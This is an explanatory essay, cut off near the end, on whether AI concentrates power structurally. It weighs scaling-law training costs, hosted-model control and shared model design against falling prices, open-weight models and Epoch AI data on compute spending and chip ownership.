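# Whether AI concentrates power by its nature: training costs, hosted models and shared design

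## The claim that AI concentrates power by its nature

Structural concentration is concentration of power that comes from how a technology works and what it costs, and that would arise under many different laws. Those who apply the idea to artificial intelligence claim that a few companies or governments will control the most capable systems whatever legislators do. These systems are very expensive to build, most people use them through somebody else's servers, and a developer's choices about how a system behaves apply to everyone who uses it. Sceptics point to models that anyone can download and models small enough to run on a personal computer.

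Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, wrote on X on August 15, 2026 that AI is "*structurally* a technology that tends to concentrate power" and that regulation was not the cause. In a parenthesis, he attributed the tendency to "the extreme implications of the scaling laws". Scaling laws are the observed pattern that models improve as developers use more computing power to train them. In June, *Policy on the AI Exponential* (Amodei, 2026) had said that these laws have more than a decade of evidence behind them, and that if they held for another year or two, the result would probably be what Amodei calls a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". This bears on the concentration of power because someone would own the datacenter.

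### The exchange with Baker, Sacks and LeCun

The August post was a reply to Gavin Baker, chief investment officer of Atreides Management. On the *All-In* podcast, Baker had said that Amodei remarked that Anthropic "might be the only private company in the world at some point", according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Left as the Only Private Company in the World*. Baker said he had heard this from several people he trusted. Anthropic's communications chief called the story "complete and utter nonsense". *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI'* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Sacks, the podcast's co-host and a former AI adviser to President Trump, pointed out that Amodei himself never addressed it directly. The remark is therefore hearsay, but the argument that followed doesn't depend on whether Amodei made it.

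Baker's own argument, as summarised by the Japanese site TechFeed, is that there are two possible responses if AI is dangerous. We can treat it as too dangerous to spread and leave it with a few companies and politicians, or treat it as too dangerous to concentrate and spread it as widely as possible. Baker chooses the second, arguing that trusting absolute power to be benevolent has rarely turned out well.

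Amodei called this a false choice. He wrote that good institutions can "vest power in ideas rather than people". He offered the courts as a crude analogy, since they are sometimes stuffy and elitist but protect vulnerable people much better than mob justice does. He wants rules that are strictest for the frontier companies, including his own, and that leave room for open-weight models, which can be downloaded. He thinks those models help somewhat but mostly shift power towards whoever has the most chips. Kahn also reports that Amodei distinguishes a tendency to concentrate from a future in which only one or a few companies exist.

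Amodei agrees that open models can widen access, competition and customers' control, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). But when Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, published an open letter in support of open weights in July, Anthropic was the only leading frontier developer that did not sign, as 高 (2026) reported in *分散还是集中* for the Chinese business outlet Yicai. Baker took the list of signatures as proof that the matter was closed. Amodei rejected the letter's claim that open models necessarily make AI safer or favour defenders over attackers in cybersecurity. He was already worried about concentration before August, as Angelo (2026) showed in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei expresses deep discomfort*, which reported in February on his unease at how suddenly and accidentally power had gathered in the industry.

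Sacks answered on August 17 with nine points. He wrote that Amodei thinks frontier AI is "too powerful to distribute", while Sacks and his allies think it is "too powerful to centralize". He denied opposing all regulation. He objected to rules that an industry shapes to keep others out, which he accuses Anthropic of seeking.

Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, supported open models. He argued that AI amplifies human intelligence by improving access to knowledge, as the printing press and the internet did, and that a society needs AI systems with varied values for the same reason it needs varied media. He had made a similar comparison earlier to defend access to Anthropic's products against the state. After the US government blocked foreigners from using two of the company's models in June, he compared the move to banning the printing press, as quoted in TechCentral.ie's *LeCun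 blasts Fable and Mythos bans* (2026).

Most of this dispute is about what to do, and surprisingly little is about whether the structural claim is true. Baker's dilemma and Sacks's slogan are both about whether to let somebody concentrate AI, and both rest on the assumption that somebody could. Baker and Sacks could accept everything Amodei wrote about scaling and still want AI spread as widely as possible, as long as they admitted that spreading it takes some effort. The signatures on the July letter show which policy companies prefer, not whether the claim is true. Ma (2026), in *Dario Amodei admits AI suffers from a crisis of trust*, treated the structural claim as a concession by Amodei, and it is one, because he heads a company that would hold some of the power. But the claim also helps his case, because if scaling concentrates power anyway, blocking regulation will not keep power dispersed.

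LeCun comes closest to denying the claim when he compares AI to the printing press, the standard example of a technology that weakened a few institutions' control over knowledge. The comparison fits the copying of finished models well, since a copy costs almost nothing. It is a poor fit for running them, because a reader can read a book without a press, but a model needs hardware every time it answers.

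### How a model is made and run

The dispute is mostly about large language models, programs that take in text and produce text, and that increasingly carry out tasks on a computer in the same way. A model consists of a very long list of numbers, called weights, and a comparatively short program for combining them with an input. Before training, the weights are random and the output is gibberish. During training, the developer has the model predict each next fragment of an enormous amount of text, and after every batch adjusts the weights slightly to make the correct fragments more likely. In a later stage, called post-training, the developer adjusts the same weights using other material, such as sample conversations and graded answers, to shape the model's tone and values and set what it should refuse to do.

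AI takes compute, meaning both the computing work and the chips that do it. Researchers measure the work in FLOP, or single arithmetic operations, and chip capacity in H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the computing power of one H100, a data-centre chip made by Nvidia. Most AI chips belong to the hyperscalers, the very large cloud and internet companies: Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle.

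Scaling laws relate training compute to a model's prediction error, usually as a power law. If C is the compute spent on training, the part of the error that training can remove shrinks roughly in proportion to C^(−α), where α is a small positive number. Each tenfold increase in C therefore cuts that part of the error by about the same fraction. The structural argument requires both that more compute keeps helping and that each further step takes a multiple of the compute used for the one before. When Amodei describes the laws as predicting an exponential rise in "general cognitive capabilities", he adds a second empirical claim, that lower prediction error keeps turning into useful skill. The record of the past few years supports this claim, which does not follow from the curve alone.

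Inference is the use of a trained model to produce answers. Each answer costs a tiny fraction of what training cost, but someone must have the model's weights loaded on suitable hardware, and it matters a great deal to the user who that is. A hosted model runs on the servers of an operator, which is often the developer and sometimes another company, such as a cloud provider. The user sends text to those servers over the internet, and they compute a reply and send it back. Hosted models generally also receive a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that comes before the user's message and that the user often cannot see. A local model runs on hardware the user owns or controls, so the user needs the weights.

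An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, though the developer may keep the training data and code private. A frontier model is one of the most capable in existence at a given time, so a model can stop being a frontier model without changing. The lag of a class of models, such as open-weight models, is the time it takes that class to reach a level of capability after a frontier model does. Developers who are behind can shorten the lag by distillation, which means training their own model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model.

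### Power, and three places where it can gather

Power here means the ability to decide what other people can do or know without their agreement. It is concentrated when few parties hold it and the people affected cannot easily go elsewhere. For example, the only two bakeries in a town do not have concentrated power if residents can easily get flour and ovens.

In *Many Are Focused on the Wrong Questions When it Comes to AI*, written for the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), Stanley (2025) lists what could happen if one company or a handful controlled the language models that everyone uses. They could filter what people learn through the models. They could choose which of a model's biases to correct, or add new ones too subtle to detect. They could shut out people they disliked, as credit card companies already block payments to some businesses and journalists. They would probably keep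 technical advances secret and watch their users, who type things into these systems that they would tell a therapist. Stanley thinks all this would follow even if AI stopped improving tomorrow.

Konwinski (2026), in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, asks separately who gets access to AI, who gets to build it and who gets to decide. The answers can differ, and a good deal of confusion comes from running them together. A forum post, *Distinguishing ways AI can be "concentrated"*, sorts the matter into three layers:

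- Development: how many organisations build the most advanced models.
- Service provision: how many organisations run models on their servers and offer them to others. One developer could license its model to a hundred hosts.
- Control: how many people direct what the models do, by giving them tasks, feeding them inputs or adjusting them with further training.

According to the post's reading of the evidence, AI development is becoming concentrated, provision shows moderately strong signs of consolidating, and control is more diffuse because a great many users tell these systems what to do every day. People who call AI highly concentrated and people who call it highly decentralised can therefore both be right if they are describing different layers.

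A commenter under the post objected that the layers form a chain, so whoever controls the first two can cut everyone else off, and the third stays diffuse only as long as they allow it. The reply compared hosted AI to rented servers. Amazon has final control over the machines it rents out, but it depends on its customers' money and in practice lets them run more or less what they like. Contracts and law could make that arrangement more secure, much as a bank account belongs to the depositor although the bank holds the money. The reply conceded that people might misjudge who was in control, and that a government could nationalise the whole business.

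The commenter has the stronger argument, at least for hosted models. The protections the reply offers (revenue, contracts and legal duties) all come from outside the technology. In June 2026, users abroad were directing Anthropic's Fable 5 as freely as anyone until the Trump administration temporarily restricted foreign access to it. Anthropic's interest in keeping those customers did not protect them. Kahn mentions a report that the British government has since begun assessing how losing access to American frontier models would affect the country. The restriction was a legal act that a different government might never have imposed. But an order to one company was enough to put it into effect worldwide, because that company controlled the servers the model ran on.

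### Three arguments from the technology

The case for structural concentration is really three arguments, and people tend to slide from one to another. Spelled out, the argument from compute goes:

1. Models become more capable as developers spend more compute on training them.
2. Each further step takes a multiple of the compute that the last one took.
3. Only a few organisations can pay for the next step.
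4. For much of what matters, a less capable model is a poor substitute.
5. So a few organisations control the models that matter most.

The argument from visibility concerns running models and has little to do with building them:

1. A hosted model can answer only if the user's text reaches the operator's servers in a form they can process.
2. The operator controls those servers, and so can record the text, change the instructions or the model, or refuse service.
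3. Most people use models hosted by a few operators.
4. So a few operators can watch and alter what most people do with AI.

And the argument from shared design:

1. Every copy of a model has the same weights, and so much the same habits and values.
2. A small group of people at the developer chooses those habits and values, mostly in post-training and in the system prompt.
3. Millions of people rely on the same few models to read, write and decide.
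4. So a few choices by a few people shape what millions read, write and decide.

The arguments are less independent than they seem. The second and third begin with premises about how the technology works, but they reach concentration only through their third premise, which is about how many models and operators people use. If a thousand companies hosted a thousand different models, each operator could still see its own users' text and each developer would still put its habits into every copy of its model, but nobody would hold much power over the public at large. If anything in the technology keeps the number of models and operators small, it is the cost of compute. Ordinary commercial causes, such as customer habit or a well-placed default, could also keep it small, and the concentration would then be real but not peculiar to AI.

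The weak point of the first argument is its fourth premise. Scaling laws explain why the best model is expensive, but not how much anyone loses by using the second best, or last year's best at a small fraction of the price.

### Required or only favoured

In 1945 George Orwell argued that weapons which are complex, costly and hard to make, such as tanks, lend themselves to despotism, while muskets and rifles are "inherently democratic". Stanley applies this framing to AI. He writes that when ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, it looked to him very much like a tank, because a handful of giant companies had the money, data and expertise to build something like it. By August 2025 he was less sure, because more developers could build models, the models were becoming a commodity, and compression had made it possible to do useful work on local machines.

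Orwell's two categories fit most technologies poorly. In 1980, the political theorist Langdon Winner drew a more useful distinction, between technologies that require a particular form of authority and those that are merely compatible with one. Nuclear power was his example of the first. He argued that because a reactor is large, intricate and dangerous, it needs hierarchical management, strict security and central control under any government. Solar power is compatible with decentralised, democratic arrangements, because people can install it on a small scale, with less expertise and no risk of catastrophe. It does not require such arrangements, though, and Stanley notes that a government could build solar power in a centralised, authoritarian way.

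For each mechanism by which AI might concentrate power, we can ask whether the concentration would remain if the law were different, and whether the technology requires it or only favours it. Concentration is structural in the strong sense if it would survive every plausible change of law because the technology can't work without it. It is structural in a weaker sense if the technology only makes it cheaper or easier than the alternatives, so that it appears under most laws but determined people could avoid it with extra expense or effort. It is not structural if changing a statute would end it.

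Stanley's other examples show how much the weaker sense leaves open to change. Broadcast television suits a despot because one transmitter reaches millions of receivers, but independent control, free speech rights and the protection of competition can neutralise that advantage. The photocopier suits dissidents, including the Soviet dissidents who used it, until manufacturers add marks that trace a page to the machine that printed it. With television, the law leaves the transmitter in place and limits what its owner may do. Amodei's "rules of the road" are a similar remedy, since he wants institutions to constrain the frontier companies and doesn't assume that these companies will become numerous. He also claims only the weaker kind of structure when he writes that AI "tends to" concentrate power.

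A single product can also concentrate power partly because the technology requires it and partly because of business decisions. Cosmos Institute's *Why Centralized AI Is Not Our Inevitable Future* accepts that centralised models may be a practical necessity because of the capital they need, but argues that the danger lies in bundling them with centralised storage of people's personal data. A developer can train a large model without storing its users' personal data, so the bundling is a business decision that a law or a rival product could reverse.

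Answers to the second question can also become outdated. Computers in the 1960s were large, expensive machines from companies like IBM. *All Watched Over*, a 2026 essay on the blog Windows on Theory, recalls the Californian hobbyists who thought small, cheap computers could be tools of liberation and helped to bring about the personal computer. The essay fully accepts the scaling laws, notes that AI systems are getting bigger whereas computers got smaller, and allows that concentration could be the "default path". But it argues that people and legislatures can depart from that path by trading some efficiency for autonomy. This is a fair description of a technology that favours concentration without requiring it, but the essay does not say how much efficiency they would have to give up. Many societies would accept losing a few per cent, but they might not accept falling several years behind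 a rival.

Stanley proposed watching three things. The first is whether training and running language models becomes big science, on the scale of the Manhattan Project or a space telescope, or stays within reach of many. The second is whether people can run desirable models on local hardware, which would take away the large companies' means of gatekeeping, censoring and prying. The third is whether open-source models and research stay healthy, which would keep any one company from having a monopoly. These correspond fairly well to the arguments from compute, visibility and shared design.

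Stanley's wording implies an unstated disagreement with Amodei. He asks about the models "people want to use", while Amodei's argument concerns the frontier. If a model some months old, running on a rented server or a good laptop, does nearly everything that people and small firms need, a few companies could own the entire frontier and most of the public could still ignore them. But if only the newest models can do the things that decide who wins in business, research or war, access to last year's models offers little protection.

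## What it costs to build a frontier model

The argument from compute depends on how much better a model gets when its developer spends more on training it. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI and Amodei among them, trained language models of many sizes and recorded how well each one predicted text it had not seen. They measured this as loss, a number that is high when a model gives little probability to the fragment of text that actually comes next, and that falls towards zero as the model becomes surer of the right one. When they plotted loss against training compute, with both axes marked off in powers of ten, the best results lay close to a straight line. This is the power law already described, with α at about 0.05:

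L = k × C^(−0.05)

Here L is the loss, and k is a constant that depends on the text and the units. Later researchers added a minimum loss to the formula, because no model can predict everything people write.

### Diminishing returns and the biggest spender

With an exponent of 0.05, ten times the compute cuts the loss by about 11%, because 10^(−0.05) is about 0.89. A hundred times the compute cuts it by 21%. Halving the loss would take about a million (2^20) times the compute. Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute that tracks the inputs to AI, estimates that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. With the same exponent, a year of such growth lowers the loss by about 8%.

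Returns to training compute diminish steeply, which seems to count against the argument that AI concentrates power by its nature. A developer with half the leader's compute would have a loss only 3.5% higher. The biggest spender gains a large advantage only if small differences in loss matter a lot.

There are some reasons to think they are. Loss is an average over every fragment of the text, and most fragments are easy. A large model already gets the grammar and the common facts right, so much of the loss that further training can remove sits in the hard places, such as the next line of a proof. A small fall in the average can mean a large improvement there. Small errors also compound over long tasks. Suppose a job takes a hundred steps and one mistake ruins it. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time finishes the job 37% of the time, and one that gets each step right 99.5% of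 the time finishes it 61% of the time. (Those percentages only illustrate the arithmetic, since no scaling law gives a model's error rate per step.)

The other reasons are economic. A developer pays for training once and can then sell the model to everyone, so the company with the most customers has the lowest training cost per customer. If customers facing similar prices mostly choose the better model, a slight lead can bring in a large share of the revenue, which then pays for the next training run. In many industries, a factory eventually reaches a size beyond which growing brings no advantage, and smaller firms can compete by reaching that size. Nobody had found such a point on the scaling curve, and the power law had no plateau in the range that Kaplan and colleagues tested. How much a slight lead is worth also depends on the market, though, so it can't be worked out from the exponent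 alone.

### What changed after 2020

In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind showed that developers were making their models too large for the amount of text they trained them on. Training takes roughly six operations per weight per fragment of text, so the same compute can train a large model on little text or a smaller one on more. Their model Chinchilla, with 70 billion weights and 1.4 trillion fragments of text, beat DeepMind's earlier Gopher, which used about as much compute but had 280 billion weights and 300 billion fragments. Since then developers have often trained small models on even more text than Hoffmann's team recommended. This wastes some training compute, but the finished model is cheaper to run.

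Reinforcement learning has also become a large part of training. The model attempts problems whose answers a computer can check, such as in mathematics or programming, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. The 2020 exponent describes text prediction, so it does not measure how quickly skill improves with this kind of practice.

Developers also found that they could improve a model's performance after training by using more compute for each answer. Reasoning models, which OpenAI introduced with o1 in 2024, write out their working at length before they answer, and they tend to do better on hard problems when they write more of it. This moves part of the cost from training to use, so a developer with a modest training budget can raise its scores, but someone has to pay for the extra compute on every question.

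The 11% figure is therefore best read as a record of the kind of returns that persuaded developers to scale up. It shouldn't be used to calculate what the next tenfold increase will bring.

### A training run in dollars

Jean-Stanislas Denain and Cheryl Wu of Epoch AI turn compute into money with a short formula, which they give in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (2026):

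cost = FLOP ÷ (peak FLOP per second × utilisation × 3600) × price per chip-hour

Utilisation is the fraction of a chip's peak speed that the developer gets in practice. It is well below one because chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from other chips. The 3600 converts seconds into hours.

The largest training run in Epoch AI's data is xAI's Grok 4, at approximately 5×10^26 FLOP. An H100 chip has a peak of 9.89×10^14 FLOP per second at the numerical precision commonly used for training. At 35% utilisation, one chip performs about 1.25×10^18 FLOP an hour, so the run takes about 400 million chip-hours. At $2 per chip-hour, it costs about $800 million. A developer with 100,000 of these chips would need about five and a half months to complete it.

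The estimate depends heavily on its assumptions and is of little use without them. Denain and Wu assume a price of $1.50 to $3.00 an hour and 15% to 35% utilisation for ordinary training. At 15% and $2, the same run costs $1.9 billion. Reinforcement learning uses the chips even less efficiently, because the model spends most of that stage generating attempts. Denain and Wu assume 5% to 20% utilisation for it in their main text and 1% to 10% in their appendix. If half of the 5×10^26 operations were reinforcement learning at 10% utilisation, and the rest ordinary training at 35%, the run would cost about $1.8 billion at $2 an hour.

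The cost of a training run also depends on whether the developer rents or owns its chips. Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024), in *How much does it cost to train frontier AI models?*, estimated costs for up to 45 models in two ways. One method counted wear on the hardware and the energy used, and the other used the market rent for the hardware. The rental figures were about twice as high on average, so an $800 million run at rental prices might cost a developer with its own chips something like $400 million.

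Most models cost far less than the record. Anthropic told the business professor Ethan Mollick that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in early 2025, cost "a few tens of millions of dollars" to train, according to a note that the programmer Simon Willison reproduced. The company added that future models would be much bigger.

### The research around the run

The formula covers only the cost of the final training run, which produces the model a company releases. Before that run, researchers test ideas at smaller scales, generate synthetic training data, and train models that are never released. For a long time, outsiders could only guess how much this work cost. Epoch AI had estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research compute in 2024 and about a tenth of that on final runs, but the estimate covered one company in one year.

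Two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, listed their shares in Hong Kong in January 2026 and had to disclose what they spent on research compute. Denain and Wu compared a year of each company's spending with the estimated cost of the final runs for models that came out one quarter later, using the formula to price each run. Because they did not know the exact utilisation or chip prices, they repeated the calculation 50,000 times with values drawn at random from plausible ranges.

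| Company | Research compute spending | Share that went to final runs |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (2024) | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax (late 2024 to late 2025) | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai (mid-2024 to mid-2025) | $216 million | 12.3% |

MiniMax's higher share depends heavily on one video model, Hailuo 02. Its final run may have cost between $5 million and $51 million, and the middle estimate makes up about 40% of the company's training total. Without the Hailuo models, the share drops to about 12%, though that figure is somewhat too low because Denain and Wu could not subtract the research that went into those models. They also point out that they measured dollars rather than operations. Experiments use chips less efficiently than final runs do, so the final runs' share of computing is probably higher.

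The evidence is limited, as Denain and Wu acknowledge, because it covers only three companies and has wide error bars. They draw no firm conclusion about why the shares differ. But at all three companies the final run accounted for far less than half of the spending, even though OpenAI's research budget was more than twenty times either of the others. At OpenAI's ratio, a company that released one $800 million model in a year would spend over $8 billion on research compute.

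Reaching the frontier costs much more than the headline figure for a training run because a company must also pay for experiments, including the ones that fail. A company that follows may spend less, since it can skip many of the failures if it already knows which experiments worked.

### What developers spend now

Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or close to $40 billion a year. The company spent $433 million in all of 2023. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic's compute spending has been growing about fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold, and OpenAI's cloud bill for 2025 reportedly exceeded $15 billion.

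Only part of this spending goes to building models. Epoch AI estimates from press reports that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on research compute and $2.7 billion on running models for customers in 2025, out of total expenses of $9.7 billion. Epoch AI calls these estimates somewhat speculative, but they at least show that a frontier developer can recover a good part of its compute bill by selling access to its existing models.

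In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic had revenue of $17 billion and operating expenses of $17.5 billion, according to its filing for a stock market listing, as reported in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026). Some of the loss came from a $2 billion charge for matching employees' donations, but Anthropic attributed it mainly to compute rented at short notice. This compute costs "significantly more" than compute bought under multi-year contracts, according to the filing, quoted in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026). Anthropic has now signed about $895 billion of purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for compute and infrastructure.

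So a developer that can credibly promise to pay for years gets its compute more cheaply than one that can't. This adds to the leaders' advantage, but it comes from their size, as it does for large buyers in many industries, and not from scaling laws.

Epoch AI estimates that a typical data centre with one gigawatt of power for its computing equipment costs $38 billion up front and $0.9 billion a year to operate. Its model assumes that a US hyperscaler owns the site, fills it with Nvidia's GB200 systems and runs it on grid power. Spread over the life of the equipment, the total comes to about $8.5 billion a year, but it would be about $13 billion if the chips had to be replaced after three years and $7 billion if they lasted seven. On the same assumptions, electricity costs only around $0.6 billion a year, so frontier compute is expensive mostly because of the hardware. Epoch AI has also estimated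 the cost at $44 billion per gigawatt of server power, including $30 billion for computing hardware.

The largest site that Epoch AI knows of is the one Amazon built for Anthropic at New Carlisle, Indiana, which has the capacity of roughly 700,000 H100s. At 35% utilisation, it could complete a training run the size of Grok 4's in about 24 days. Renting the computing power for that run would cost $800 million, while the site cost about $35 billion to build. A developer that could never afford to build such a site could therefore still rent the capacity for a few weeks, if an owner has that many connected chips free and is willing to rent them out.

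### Borrowing the money

A company can spend on this scale before it is rich, as Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) shows. Anthropic announced a $50 billion building programme in November 2025, when its revenue was running at less than $9 billion a year. Investors have since lent nearly $50 billion towards it.

About $34.5 billion of that pays for more than a gigawatt of Google's TPU chips. A company set up for the purpose borrows the money, buys the chips and leases them to Anthropic for five years, and the lease payments repay the lenders. Broadcom, a chip company that profits when more TPUs are sold, has promised to cover much of the loss on $30 billion of the debt if Anthropic stops paying. Lenders accepted 5.75% interest on most of the debt with this protection and asked for 8.5% on the $4.5 billion without it. The gap is partly because the protected lenders also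 get repaid first. Google gives similar support to the loans for five data centres.

Epoch AI concludes that finance is unlikely to limit the growth of frontier compute in the near term. This complicates the claim that only a few organisations can pay for the next step. Funding depends on whether lenders believe in a company's future revenue, and in late 2025 they backed a company whose revenue was a fraction of its proposed spending. But most of that money came with a guarantee from a large supplier, and the company was already at the frontier, whereas a newcomer would have to find both willing lenders and a guarantor.

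### The share that goes to staff

Research staff are also a large expense. Cottier and colleagues studied four models closely, including GPT-4 and Google's Gemini Ultra, and found that research staff's pay, including shares, made up 29% to 49% of development costs. Hardware made up 47% to 67%, and energy the remaining 2% to 6%.

Staff's share appears smaller in more recent company accounts, though these use a different measure, the share of all operating expenses. According to figures collected by Epoch AI, staff made up about 15% of expenses at MiniMax in the first nine months of 2025 and about 23% at Z.ai in the first half of the year. At Anthropic, staff and all other non-compute costs together came to about 30% for 2025. If compute spending keeps tripling or quadrupling each year, pay will probably shrink as a share of the total, since no company can quadruple its research staff every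 year for long.

This matters to the structural argument because researchers can leave and take their know-how to a new company, while a data centre stays with its owner. Several frontier developers, including Anthropic, were started by people who had left another one.

### The forecast of billion-dollar runs

Cottier and colleagues found that the cost of the final training run for frontier models had grown by a factor of 2.4 a year since 2016, with a plausible range of 2.0 to 3.1. They forecast that the largest runs would cost more than a billion dollars by 2027, too much for all but the best-funded organisations.

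Cottier and colleagues measure the cost of a training run by counting energy and wear on hardware. By that measure, no public estimate had reached a billion dollars by the summer of 2026. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* charts the cost of the most expensive run in Epoch AI's database over time. In July 2026 the record was in the hundreds of millions of dollars, roughly ten times the cost of GPT-4 in 2023. That is about a doubling each year, at the bottom of the range that Cottier and colleagues gave.

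However, the database covers only some models, and leading developers rarely publish the information needed to estimate their training costs. Anthropic seems to have spent 60% of its compute budget on research in 2025, and OpenAI put a tenth of its research compute spending into final training runs in 2024. If both shares apply to Anthropic's current spending, it puts about $2.4 billion a year into final runs, divided among several models. A billion-dollar run may therefore already have happened, even though outsiders can't document it.

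The forecast looks roughly right about the cost of a single training run, though perhaps slightly early. It was much too low as an estimate of the cost of competing at the frontier. Anthropic now spends ten times the forecast amount on compute every quarter, because the research before a run and the work of serving the model afterward have grown so large.

### Cheaper every year

The obvious objection is that AI is quickly getting cheaper. *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman 2026) tracked the cheapest way to reach given scores on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill, and found that the cost fell by about 47% a quarter from 2023, or thirteenfold a year. A shorter version, *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye 2026), estimates that OpenAI's o3 cost about 30 cents a question to score 75% on GPQA Diamond, an exam with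 PhD-level science questions. Less than eighteen months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for $0.0004 a question, a fall of about 725-fold (Tabarrok 2026, *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly*).

Other measures show slower declines. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) found that the price of a given benchmark score fell by a factor of five to ten each year. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) tracked the posted prices of 3,208 models from 86 providers and found that, adjusted for quality, they roughly halved each year. But the price buyers paid per completed task stopped falling, because reasoning models use many more tokens (fragments of text) per task.

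Much of the disagreement arises because the estimates assume different buyers. Roodman's buyer wants a fixed score and switches to whichever model reaches it most cheaply. Zhu's index reflects the whole market, including people who keep moving to newer models that do more work per answer. Zhu's result is also sensitive to the choice of benchmarks. Leaving out those whose questions may have leaked into training data changed the index by 0.49 log points a year, when the whole measured decline was 0.73. Still, every measure of the price of a fixed level of capability shows it falling fast.

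These prices are all for running models. Training has also become more efficient, though more slowly. Anson Ho and colleagues at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the compute needed to train a language model to a given level of performance had been halving about every eight months, or falling by a factor of about 2.8 a year.

None of this has made the leaders spend less. They use the same improvements to get more out of a larger budget, and cheaper answers lead people to ask for many more of them. In *AI's compute wars* (2026), Axios expected the hyperscalers' capital spending on AI to reach nearly $700 billion in 2026, even as the cost per unit of compute fell. Tabarrok adds that frontier developers can also sell older levels of capability cheaply, so falling prices do not necessarily send customers to competitors. Falling prices do put some pressure on the leaders, though. Nolan reports that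 price cuts and discounts took about $600 million off Anthropic's revenue growth between the second and third quarters.

### The cost of being first

The cost of reaching a given capability can fall while the cost of being first to a new one rises. If a frontier run costs $800 million today, the price of the newest frontier run grows 2.4 times a year, the compute needed for a fixed level of capability falls by a factor of 2.8 a year, and chip prices stay the same, then a year from now the newest frontier run would cost about $1.9 billion, while matching today's would cost about $290 million.

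| Years from now | Final run for that year's frontier model | Final run to match today's frontier model |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $800 million | $800 million |
| 1 | $1.9 billion | $280 million |
| 2 | $4.6 billion | $100 million |
| 3 | $11 billion | $35 million |

This is an illustration, not a forecast, since growth of 2.4 times a year cannot continue indefinitely. On these assumptions, a developer with a tenth of the leader's training budget stays about fourteen months behind as long as their budgets grow at the same rate. A developer whose budget stays at $800 million keeps improving through efficiency gains, but only about half as fast as the frontier, so it falls another half-year behind each year. Real followers may do better, because they can learn from what the leaders release.

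Users face a similar gap. Gundlach and colleagues found that much of the progress on advanced benchmarks had required models that cost more to run, so new capabilities tend to be expensive to use at first. Epoch AI imagines an AI that can perfectly copy the web interface of a complex economic model at a cost of $50,000. If the cost fell five- to tenfold a year, the same job would cost between $500 and $2,000 two years later. Most people who need an interface can wait that long, but someone searching a rival's software for undiscovered flaws may find none left by then.

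## Who holds the chips and how many firms can compete

Staying at the frontier takes billions of dollars of compute a year, so the number of companies that can do it depends partly on who has the chips. But a developer can rent chips instead of owning them. OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the strongest developers, rent nearly all the chips they use.

### Owners

The five hyperscalers owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) reports that Google alone had the equivalent of about 5 million H100s, roughly a quarter of the world total. Almost 4 million of that came from TPUs, the chips Google designs for itself. Chinese companies held just over 5%, a share that had fallen over time. That figure excludes chips smuggled past American export controls and capacity rented abroad,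 but Epoch AI doubts that smuggling comes close to making up the difference.

Epoch AI converts every chip in these figures into H100-equivalents by its peak speed, but chips fall short of their peaks by different amounts. It also counts chips when the vendor delivers them, which can be weeks or months before anyone switches them on.

The hyperscalers use their chips in several ways, which Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* does not rank by size. All except Meta rent compute to other companies. Google and Meta use a great deal of compute to choose which posts, videos and advertisements people see. Google, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon also build their own large models, though Google and Meta seem much further along.

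### Users

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (September 2026) estimates how much compute five developers were using for research, training and inference at the end of 2025. SpaceXAI is the former xAI, now owned by SpaceX. The last column shows each middle estimate as a share of the H100-equivalents running worldwide at that date, which Epoch AI puts at roughly 16 million.

| Developer | Middle estimate (H100-equivalents) | 90% range | Share of world total |
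|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 | 11% |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 | 10% |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 | 7% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 | 6% |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 | 4% |

The evidence for OpenAI's figure is unusually good because the company disclosed the electrical power of the data centres it used: 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 at the end of 2024 and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Google and Meta do not disclose how they divide their chips between frontier models and other uses, so the ranges for them are wide, and Epoch AI acknowledges some guesswork in *AI Chip Users* (2026). Google DeepMind may well have had more compute than OpenAI. On the middle estimates, the largest user had less than three times as much compute as the smallest, which is a modest gap given that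 each step up the scaling curve takes a multiple of the compute needed for the last.

Together the five used about 6.1 million H100-equivalents, or 38% of the total. In May, Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) had also concluded that they probably used less than half. The total of 16 million assumes that new chips take three months to install. If they take six, only about 12 million were running, and the five used about half.

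The rest of the AI compute went to smaller developers, to companies running open-weight models, and to systems for recommendations, images, biology and robotics. Most of it was already doing something its owners or tenants valued, so a newcomer could not just take it over. But the leading developers did not control a lot of AI compute, and a customer with enough money could bid for it.

There may soon be less of it. OpenAI's compute roughly quadrupled in 2025, while the world's stock tripled. Epoch AI works through a deliberately naive illustration in which the top two developers start with 20% of the world's compute and these growth rates continue:

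share after t years = 20% × (4/3)^t

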